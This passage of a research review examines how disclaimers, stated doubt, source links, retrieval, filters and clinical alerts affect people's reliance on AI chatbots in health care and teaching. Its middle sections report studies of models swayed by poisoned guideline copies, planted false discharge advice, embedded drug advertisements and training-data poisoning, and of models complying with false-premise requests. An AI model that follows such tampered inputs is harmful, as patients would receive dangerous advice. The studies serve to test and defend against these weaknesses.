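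Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect (p = .071). The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but not for emotional companionship.

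Zhou and colleagues predicted that the cards would make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, but confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about language models were the most confident, so a fall in their confidence could be an improvement. Confidence rose only among participants who already knew more, although the researchers measured that knowledge with just two questions.

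The experiment had no group without a warning, so it can't show the effect of the standard warning. It also didn't measure whether anyone followed wrong advice. Participants spent 24 minutes on the study on average, and those in the card groups had to rate each risk and write a comment, which is far more than products require of their users. Their trust may have been low partly because they had just read several examples of bad answers.

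One participant commented that "some of the responses I thought were fine" until the card explained the problem. Many resolved to verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. Patients would have to check a new answer without a card explaining what is wrong with it.

If developers know where a system tends to fail, they can show a warning only there. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Each person judged 30 items. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's suggestions, and some saw the suggestions plus a note on ten items of a type the AI often got wrong, for example that it was 20% accurate on that type.

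People with the suggestions and notes were more accurate on the reviews and the birds than people working alone, but not on the satellite images. The notes helped most clearly with two woodpecker species that the AI kept confusing. People who saw only its suggestions identified these birds less accurately than people with no AI, and the note removed this disadvantage. The notes didn't help with the hotel reviews on which they appeared, though they could have. When an AI is right 20% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time, but participants apparently didn't make that inference.

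Even where the notes changed the results, they did not change how much people said they trusted the AI. This is another reason not to judge a warning by trust ratings alone.

The AI was wrong on seven of the ten items with a note and on one of the other twenty, so a note was a strong sign of a likely error. A health chatbot could show a similar note on questions about supplements if tests had found it weak on them. But people can ask a chatbot about anything, so its weak spots are harder to list than those of a bird classifier, and the list may be out of date after the next update. Cabrera and colleagues did not test chatbots, and their groups had only about 25 people each.

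### "I'm not sure, but..."

Doubt can also be part of the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But...*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose these answers at random. All participants could also search the web.

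| | No doubt stated | "I'm not sure, but..." | "It's not clear, but..." | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

The first-person wording significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The impersonal wording seemed to do the same, but its effects were smaller and not statistically significant. People without AI did about as well as the best AI group, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers without any stated doubt were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without AI.

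People in the first-person group were right 75.7% of the time when the answer expressed doubt and 73.6% when it didn't. Most of their advantage over the group with no stated doubt was therefore present even when the answer expressed no doubt, which suggests that it didn't come mainly from rejecting the particular answers that said "I'm not sure". Perhaps seeing a few such answers made people more careful with all of them, which is what a general disclaimer is supposed to do.

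On the answers it was attached to, the impersonal wording lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person wording lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant drop. Kim and colleagues sensibly recommend paying attention to the exact language, but the two wordings did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. With just over 90 people in each group, the experiment can't establish which is better.

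People often relied too heavily on answers even when they began with an explicit "I'm not sure". When such an answer was wrong, people still ended up with the wrong answer 48% of the time. Some may not have taken the phrase as information about the answer. One participant thought its purpose was "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong".

First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without stated doubt). A company that measures success by how often people return may therefore hesitate to add such doubt, even if it helps users get more answers right.

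### Doubt has to fall on the wrong answers

Because the researchers placed the doubt at random, it appeared as often on right answers as on wrong ones. Their experiment shows how people react to stated doubt, but not how useful it would be from a chatbot whose doubts were well founded. That depends on how much more often the chatbot expresses doubt when it is wrong:

P(wrong | doubt) / P(right | doubt) = [P(wrong) / P(right)] × [P(doubt | wrong) / P(doubt | right)]

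If the last fraction is 1, stated doubt is no more informative than a general disclaimer. If it is below 1, the doubt is misleading. The table shows three imaginary chatbots. Each gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and expresses doubt about 95 of the 950 right ones.

| Chatbot | Wrong answers with doubt | Chance of error if doubt is stated | Chance of error if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually unsure when wrong | 40 of 50 | 30% | 1% |
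| Doubt unrelated to errors | 5 of 50 | 5% | 5% |
| Confidently wrong | 1 of 50 | 1% | 5% |

A user who checked every doubtful answer from the first chatbot would make 135 checks and could find 40 errors. With the third, the user would make 96 checks and could find only one error. The other 49 would be among the answers the user had accepted without checking.

Suppose users didn't check the answers but reacted to the impersonal wording as Kim's participants did. That wording raised the share of participants who got the question right by about 15 percentage points when the chatbot was wrong, and lowered it by about 12 points when the chatbot was right. With the first chatbot, stating doubt would then save about 6 users from an error and lead 11 to miss a right answer, which would be worthwhile if an error did about twice as much harm as a missed right answer. With the third chatbot, the same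 11 would miss a right answer and almost no errors would be prevented, so an error would have to do more than 70 times as much harm.

Stated confidence helps users decide which answers to check only if it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Researchers often ask whether a model is *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, but a calibrated model can still fail to give users this help. A chatbot that was right on 95% of questions and said "I'm 95% sure" after every answer would be perfectly calibrated, yet its users would learn no more about which answers to check than they would from a general disclaimer.

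Language models often have internal information about whether an answer is likely to be right that users never see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that three older models assigned to their answers with 301 people's estimates of whether those answers were right. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models' probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the right answer only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

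The researchers then had the models write explanations of different lengths that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Readers were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded surer or was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. To see what honest wording might do, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. Readers judged the reliability of those answers considerably more accurately.

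However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A patient who learns that a dose is doubtful still doesn't know the correct dose. Stated doubt is more useful if the patient can call a pharmacist or check the packet.

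### How well do current models signal doubt?

Outsiders often can't see the internal probabilities of commercial models, so recent tests usually ask a model to state its confidence as a number. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies. When the relevant evidence was buried, the models gave a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers, and below 50 for only 9%. Results differed considerably between companies. When OpenAI's model stated a confidence in the top range, its average confidence was about 98, but it was right only about 82% of the time. The confidence stated by Anthropic's model nearly matched its accuracy on the cleaner version of the test and was slightly too high on the version with buried evidence.

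Because 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more, a user who skipped checking those answers would miss most of the errors. Low confidence can still be a good reason to check an answer. If, hypothetically, 95% of the right answers also had a confidence of 80 or more, wrong answers would be 5.6 times as likely as right ones to have a confidence below 80.

In ordinary conversation, models rarely give a numerical probability unless asked. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research showing that they tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty. It also cites a 2025 study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If health chatbots behave the same way, they may leave out doubt when patients most need to hear it. The confident misses in the psychiatric triage test described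 earlier are consistent with this.

Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately. One way is to score the stated confidence with a rule such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better, and a model with a 70% chance of being right gets its lowest score on average by stating 70%.

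- If it states 95%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27.
- If it states 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

A model trained to lower this score therefore has to stop overstating its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares leading models using a rule with this property.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers trained a model by rewarding justified confidence and penalizing overconfident errors. Before the training, the model gave almost all its wrong answers with a confidence above 50%. Afterwards, it was typically uncertain when it was wrong, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The researchers think the model already contained a signal of its uncertainty and learned to put it into words, which fits what Steyvers and colleagues found in older models. So language models don't inevitably behave like the third chatbot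 in the table. These tests didn't measure whether users follow fewer wrong answers from a model trained this way.

### Sources and explanations

A link to a source lets the reader check the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often people's final answer matched the chatbot's.

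| Chatbot's answer came with | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people follow right and wrong answers more often. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones, which is what a good cue should do. (People followed wrong answers more often than right ones in several rows because the researchers had chosen questions to which most people guess the wrong answer.)

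Sources alone worked best against over-reliance, but they aren't necessarily the best choice for every chatbot. Adding an explanation to the sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the chatbot was wrong. At those rates, leaving out the explanation would improve overall accuracy only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 43% of the time. The threshold could be far lower for medical questions, where accepting a wrong answer can do much more harm than missing a right one. Students usually need the explanation anyway, since the answer alone teaches very little.

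The links appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so their presence didn't indicate whether an answer was correct. The useful information was on the linked pages, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, participants answered correctly 24.2% of the time if they opened no sources and still only 37.0% of the time if they opened at least one. People who click may be more careful in other ways, so the difference may not be due entirely to reading the sources.

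People may also believe they have checked more than they have. In the 2024 experiment with medical questions, participants said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources in about 64% to 72% of cases, but they had clicked on a link in only 31% to 35%. Some had apparently read only the titles of the links and counted that as reading the sources.

All the sources in the 2025 experiment were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that bad links could make an answer look more trustworthy. Their results give some support to this concern, because people were more confident in their final answers when the chatbot gave sources, even if it was wrong. A patient who doesn't click can't tell an invented reference, like those in the rosacea test described earlier, from a real one. A real page may also fail to support the sentence it is cited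 for.

People were less likely to follow a wrong answer when the chatbot's explanation contradicted itself, which happened for three of the questions. In one case, the chatbot stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed the answers with contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, a program that pointed out such contradictions could help readers who know nothing about the subject, although it would not help with errors that the chatbot explained consistently.

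### Checking with the whole web at hand

Yazan and colleagues let participants look up whatever they liked, as people can outside experiments. The page with each question had a search button next to the chatbot, and participants could also use other chatbots. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. The chatbot's answers contained working links, but those links accounted for only about 1% of the visits to ordinary websites.

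People still followed wrong answers, and those who checked more ordinary websites were no more accurate. The choice of questions probably contributed, because the researchers looked for questions on which sources conflict and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. Someone who looked up which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror could easily find pages giving the chatbot's wrong answer, elephants, instead of the correct one, dolphins. A search for the usual methotrexate schedule should be more helpful, because reliable medical sites agree on it.

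People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall. But each person was no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more, so the result may reflect who uses the tools rather than the tools' effect. People more familiar with AI terms were better at avoiding the chatbot's errors, although they were no more likely to check.

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's style. Half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and half used a warm one that included emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to keep exploring the topic. Both versions gave the same content in their first answers. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm (p = .030), but their accuracy did not fall significantly. Both results are possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still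 choose another wrong one.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with the chatbot, both when it was wrong and when it was right, although the result for right answers just missed significance (p = .057). The researchers emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but their estimates don't show that the effect was smaller for right ones. A warm style may therefore simply make people more likely to agree, in which case it would do the most damage in a chatbot that is often wrong. Few participants seem to have been aware of any influence. When they explained how they had decided whether to trust the answers, only seven mentioned the chatbot's warmth, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

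## Which design measures have been tested in health care?

When a chatbot expresses doubt or links to sources, readers still have to check the answer themselves, and many don't. Developers and hospitals can also try to prevent the model from producing false answers, have a program or a person check each answer before anyone acts on it, or change how the chatbot interacts with users.

| Measure | Where it acts | Tested on | What the tests counted |
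|---|---|---|---|
| Cautionary line in the model's prompt | Before the answer | Models only | False details repeated, unsafe choices |
| Retrieval from vetted sources | Before the answer | Models only | Exam answers, choice of guideline |
| Automatic filter | Before the answer reaches the user | Models only | Harmful statements caught |
| Alerts about a clinician's decisions | Before the decision takes effect | Clinicians and their patients | Errors in records, patients' recovery |
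| Doctors reviewing AI drafts | Before the message reaches the patient | Doctors, with simulated messages | Planted errors corrected |
| Follow-up questions | During the conversation | Mostly actors playing patients | Quality of the consultation |
| Referral of emergencies | During the conversation | Mostly models only | Emergencies missed |
| Source labels and a reminder to check | Beside the answer | Older adults, with screenshots | Intentions and clicks |

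### Warning the model instead of the user

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease. After physicians checked the cases, the researchers gave them to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining how to treat the fictitious disease. This is the echoed premise described at the start of this report, in which the falsehood comes from the question.

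The models elaborated on the invented detail 66% of the time on average. With a cautionary line in the prompt, the average fell to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Having the models always pick the most probable token made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because the most probable continuation can be the false one.

The warning was in the model's prompt, where users would not have seen it. According to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where the researchers work, it was one line saying that the information provided might be inaccurate. General disclaimers give users a similar warning. But the model processes every word of its prompt and has been trained on enough medicine to identify many invented terms. The press release overstates the effect when it says the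 line cut errors "nearly in half", since the average fell by a third.

Models often don't apply relevant knowledge they have. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a test of five models that could always match a brand-name drug to its generic name. Researchers told the models that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note advising people to take acetaminophen, which is the same drug, instead. The models overwhelmingly complied with 50 such requests. A reminder to question the request may help because the model already has the knowledge needed to find the error, unlike the beginners and patients in the disclaimer experiments.

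Every case Omar and colleagues tested contained an invented detail, so the test couldn't show whether the caution also makes models doubt rare but real diseases. If, for illustration, 1% of 10,000 questions contained a false detail, cutting the error rate from 66% to 44% would prevent 22 hallucinations. But if the caution also made the model question a true detail in 1% of the other 9,900, it would cause 99 needless doubts.

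Newer models don't necessarily do better without the warning. Respan, a software vendor, reports that GPT-5 elaborated on the invented details in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-4o in the same test. That comparison used the default settings, so it doesn't show how well the warning works on GPT-5, which is now several versions old.

A larger study from Mount Sinai tested reminders against unsafe instructions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, chose between safe and potentially harmful actions in 601 prepared cases. Reminders to verify the request or pass it to someone senior reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. This 39% relative reduction is slightly larger than the average in the test with invented details.

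The researchers also ran each combination of case and conditions ten times. In about a fifth of these groups, the answers fell into more than one category, and some groups included both safe and harmful answers. A hospital that tries a question once and gets a safe answer therefore can't assume that the next user will get one too.

### Retrieval from vetted sources

With retrieval, the program puts the best-matching passages from a collection, such as a set of clinical guidelines, into the model's prompt. The developer can update the collection without retraining the model, and the reader can read the passages.

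The simplest test is to give a model the same questions with and without the retrieved passages. Xiong, Jin and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024), with six models and more than 7,000 questions, mostly from medical exams and research articles. Retrieval raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from about 61% to 72%, nearly the level of GPT-4 without retrieval. GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 73% to 80%, so it still got one question in five wrong. Current models answer many such questions correctly without help, so retrieval probably improves their exam results less. It may help more with recent guideline changes, which the model's training data can't contain.

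The clinical tools with retrieval did best in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, but retrieval may not be the only reason, because these tools may also differ from general chatbots in their instructions and underlying models. Retrieval can prevent an omission only if the search finds a passage about the missing step.

Retrieval also makes a chatbot's answers depend on the documents it retrieves, which can themselves contain errors. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026), 21 models each read 500 hospital cases and chose between a real guideline excerpt and a copy with one dangerous change. They chose the altered version 40.6% of the time overall, compared with 50% for random guessing. For the changes that mattered most for safety, such as a removed warning, a deleted allergy or a wrong dose, they chose it 54% to 62% of the time, which is above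 chance. One possible reason is that a guideline without its warnings reads like a more direct answer.

A well-kept collection shouldn't contain forged guidelines, so the 40.6% figure doesn't measure the error rate of a medical search tool. But an outdated guideline that lacks a newer warning would look much like these altered copies. The results suggest that people should remove such documents beforehand, because the model can't be relied on to reject them.

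Hospital records can contain false advice too. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted one invented recommendation into real discharge summaries. One recommendation, for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet, was to "drink cold milk". Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the nine models in the study could repeat false claims that appeared in realistic notes or social media posts.

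Text that openly tries to influence the model can also succeed. In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, Shryock (2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. A company that sells advertising in a health chatbot would have to keep the advertisements out of the model's prompt, not just label them.

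### Filters that check the answer

A program can also check the finished answer before the user sees it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises a test by Alber and colleagues, who replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. The model then produced more harmful text but did as well as before on standard tests. To catch that text, the researchers compared the model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts that links, for example, a drug to the diseases it treats.

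The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful text, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. For every 100 harmful passages, it would miss about 8 and wrongly flag about 21 harmless ones. Harmful statements are probably rarer in ordinary answers than in this test, so a larger share of the flagged text would be harmless. A filter that compares statements with known facts also can't detect missing advice, such as "go to the emergency department".

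Another approach is to have several models answer and take a vote. ICT Health's *Seven-AI voting system reduces medical hallucinations* describes such a system from Binghamton researchers. As with choosing the most common of ten solutions to a maths problem, voting does not remove errors that the models share.

### Alerts in Nairobi's clinics

The best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda built AI Consult, a program that uses GPT-4o to check what the clinician types into the patient's record. It runs whenever the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and gives one of three signals:

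- Green, a tick, means the program found no concern.
- Yellow, a ringing bell, marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red, a pop-up, marks a serious concern that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, though the clinician need not change anything.

AI Consult checks clinicians' decisions, not a chatbot's answers. Its results are still relevant because a red alert flags a specific decision, much as a cue could flag a specific chatbot answer, and the study recorded whether clinicians acted on the alerts.

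*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics. About half of the 106 clinicians, chosen at random, had access to the AI tool. For the others it ran silently, recording the alerts they would have received. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which group a clinician was in, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

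The tool prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. These figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Both rates are high, and the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. They also judged only what the clinicians had written down. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

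The colours were informative. The table shows the share of visits with each type of error, by the last signal the program gave for that type.

| Last signal | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

Clinicians could learn almost nothing about errors in testing from the signal's colour. Treatment errors were about twice as likely in visits with a red signal as in those with a green one, but a third of the green visits still had an error. A clinician who takes the green tick as approval could become less careful, much like a reader who assumes that an answer without stated doubt is correct.

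At first, clinicians largely ignored the alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the group that couldn't see the alerts, and the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and not statistically significant. Penda then made the program faster, appointed colleagues to promote it, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%. Penda also had to loosen some thresholds, because early versions raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians had no time to fill.

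The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At that rate, each additional hour of clinicians' time prevented about one diagnostic error and slightly more than one treatment error. When the waiting room is full, the extra time also makes other patients wait longer.

Patients treated with the tool did not clearly recover better than the others. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = .23), but fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. The safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. They included the death of an infant for whom the tool had raised several red alerts. This happened early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear on the screen. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

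### The randomised trial that followed

A second study, led by researchers outside OpenAI, made patients' health the main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, as judged by experts.

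Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results differ in direction partly because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

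Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is right in absolute terms, since their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. But only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a failure to begin with, so the trial can't rule out that the tool prevents a large share of them. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

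Two weeks may also be too short to detect some of the benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who found signs of a heart defect in an infant and credits AI Consult with a diagnosis she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Without it, the child might well have seemed fine for another two weeks, and the trial would not have counted a failure.

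Reviewers again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. Their odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times those of clinicians without it. But prescribing hardly changed. Clinicians used antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever about as often with the tool as without it.

An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72%. Since the panel approved of most of the advice, clinicians were probably ignoring too much of it, like the American physicians who left many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions out of their plans. The trial gave clinicians no incentive to follow the alerts,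 which may be one reason better advice did not clearly improve health.

The tool cost about four US cents per patient. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay seen in the earlier study may be avoidable, or clinicians may have spent less time because they acted on fewer alerts.

### Doctors who check AI drafts

In some hospitals, a language model drafts a reply to a patient's message, and a doctor or nurse edits and sends it. The reviewer can catch a wrong dose that the patient would have accepted, if they read the draft carefully.

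Biro and colleagues' simulation study, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care doctors answered 18 invented patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Only one doctor corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it unchanged.

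If 5% of drafts contained an error and reviewers behaved the same way, about 20 of every 1,000 messages would be sent unedited with the error in them, and more would be sent after edits that missed it. More than one in five drafts in the simulation contained an error. Doctors might check less closely in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. But the patients were fictitious, and the simulation had no comparison group of doctors writing without drafts, who would also have made mistakes.

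The patient is less able to notice an error that gets through, because the message now comes from a doctor and, in California, may carry no AI label.

In AI Consult, by contrast, the clinician decides first and the program provides feedback afterwards. A clinic could handle messages similarly by having the doctor write down the main advice before opening the draft. That would probably make errors easier to spot, but it would use some of the time the draft is supposed to save.

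### Asking before advising

A chatbot that answers the first message immediately can use only the details the user included. In more than half of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first description was incomplete. A chatbot could first ask the questions most likely to change its advice. For a headache, it could ask whether the pain came on suddenly and whether it is the worst the person has ever had.

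Google's experimental system AMIE works this way. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues tested it with trained actors, who played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and a primary care doctor by text chat. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and its diagnoses were more accurate. The doctors were not used to working by text chat, which probably put them at a disadvantage. The actors had also learned their symptoms in advance, so they may have answered more fully than a worried patient would.

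Agweyu and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2026 of chatbots in real care, one for patients moving from primary care to a specialist and one for primary care. A trial of a whole chatbot can't show how much its questions contribute. To measure that, researchers would have to give two groups the same model and let it ask questions in only one group.

Questions also take time. The physicians in Wu's trial sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, so a chatbot that needs six replies before it gives advice may lose many of its users. It also needs to check for signs of an emergency first, because someone with crushing chest pain shouldn't have to answer six questions.

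### Referring emergencies to people

Referral protects a patient only if the system recognises the emergency, and ChatGPT Health missed some emergencies in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), this was the first independent safety evaluation of the tool, published about a month after its launch.

Programs that sort patients' messages for clinic staff have similar difficulties. *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* reports a test on messages from people taking medicine for HIV. On the highest-risk messages, the best model, GPT-4.1, achieved an F1 score of 0.50. This score combines the share of high-risk messages that a program finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, so a program with 50% on both would score 0.50.

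A developer can make a chatbot miss fewer emergencies by having it refer more people, but most of the extra referrals will be unnecessary. If 50 of 10,000 health conversations are emergencies, and the chatbot refers 90% of those and 5% of the rest, it will make 45 referrals for emergencies and about 500 for other conversations.

- Emergencies referred: 50 × 0.90 = 45
- Needless referrals: 9,950 × 0.05 ≈ 498

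That is about 11 needless trips for each emergency found. This may be worthwhile for a possible heart attack, but someone without insurance could pay a large bill for nothing, and the emergency department has less time for other patients. People may also start to ignore warnings after a few false alarms, as Penda's clinicians did when the program raised too many.

Nearly all the answers in Reis's sample included advice to see a professional, but people also need to know how urgent the visit is. A direct connection to a nurse might help more, because a frightened person would not have to decide whom to call.

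### An interface for older adults

In 2025, Yu, Chen and colleagues tested a change to the screen that requires no change to the model (*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*). They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about a service or travel decision and one about poor sleep and tiredness. Half saw only the answers. The other half also saw labels such as "authoritative source A" and a short panel saying that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them and recommending that they check it with authoritative sources or a professional.

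| | Answer alone | With labels and reminder | p (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to check (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 | < .001 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 | .13 |
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 | .03 |
| Opened the source information | 27% | 42% | .07 |

Both groups understood the answers equally well, and participants did not find the fuller screen harder to read. This is useful because extra text on a small screen could easily confuse people who rarely use such tools.

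The evidence that they would actually check more is weaker. Participants saw an instruction to check in the panel and then reported whether they intended to, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Opening the source information took one tap and showed a brief neutral text, not a real source. More people opened it with the labels, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. By chance, that group also had about twice the share of people with a college education (30% against 14%). Among those who completed the survey without help, even the effect on intentions was no longer significant (p = .08).

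Both answers were cautious and correct, so Yu and colleagues could not test whether the screen protects anyone from a wrong one. Relying less on these answers would have been under-reliance. The labels also named no actual source. In a real product, a label like "authoritative source A" could make a false answer more convincing to the many people who never open the source. As in the studies of AI labels, some participants remembered a notice that wasn't there. Of those who saw the answer alone, 15% said the screen had shown a source.

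## Which design measures have been tested in teaching?

Following a chatbot's correct advice is usually enough for a patient, but a student who copies a correct solution may still be unable to do the next exercise. Developers of AI tutors therefore have to address both wrong answers and students' dependence on right ones, and a measure that helps with one problem may not help with the other.

| Measure | Wrong answers | Reliance on the AI | Learning |
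|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' solutions in the prompt, with hints only | Apparently far fewer | Fewer requests for the answer | No loss, but no gain |
| Human tutor checks every message | Tutors caught a few | Not measured | At least as good as with a human tutor alone |
| AI advises the human tutor | Not measured | Not measured | Better results at the end of a lesson, no clear gain at the end of the year |
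| AI tutor with no human checking | Not a main outcome | Many students hardly used it | From a large loss to a moderate gain |
| Answers drawn from course material | Not measured | Not measured | Gain on a test straight afterwards |

### Hints instead of answers

The best-known experiment on dependence took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

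The classes differed only in the help students had during practice:

- The control group had the textbook and their notes.
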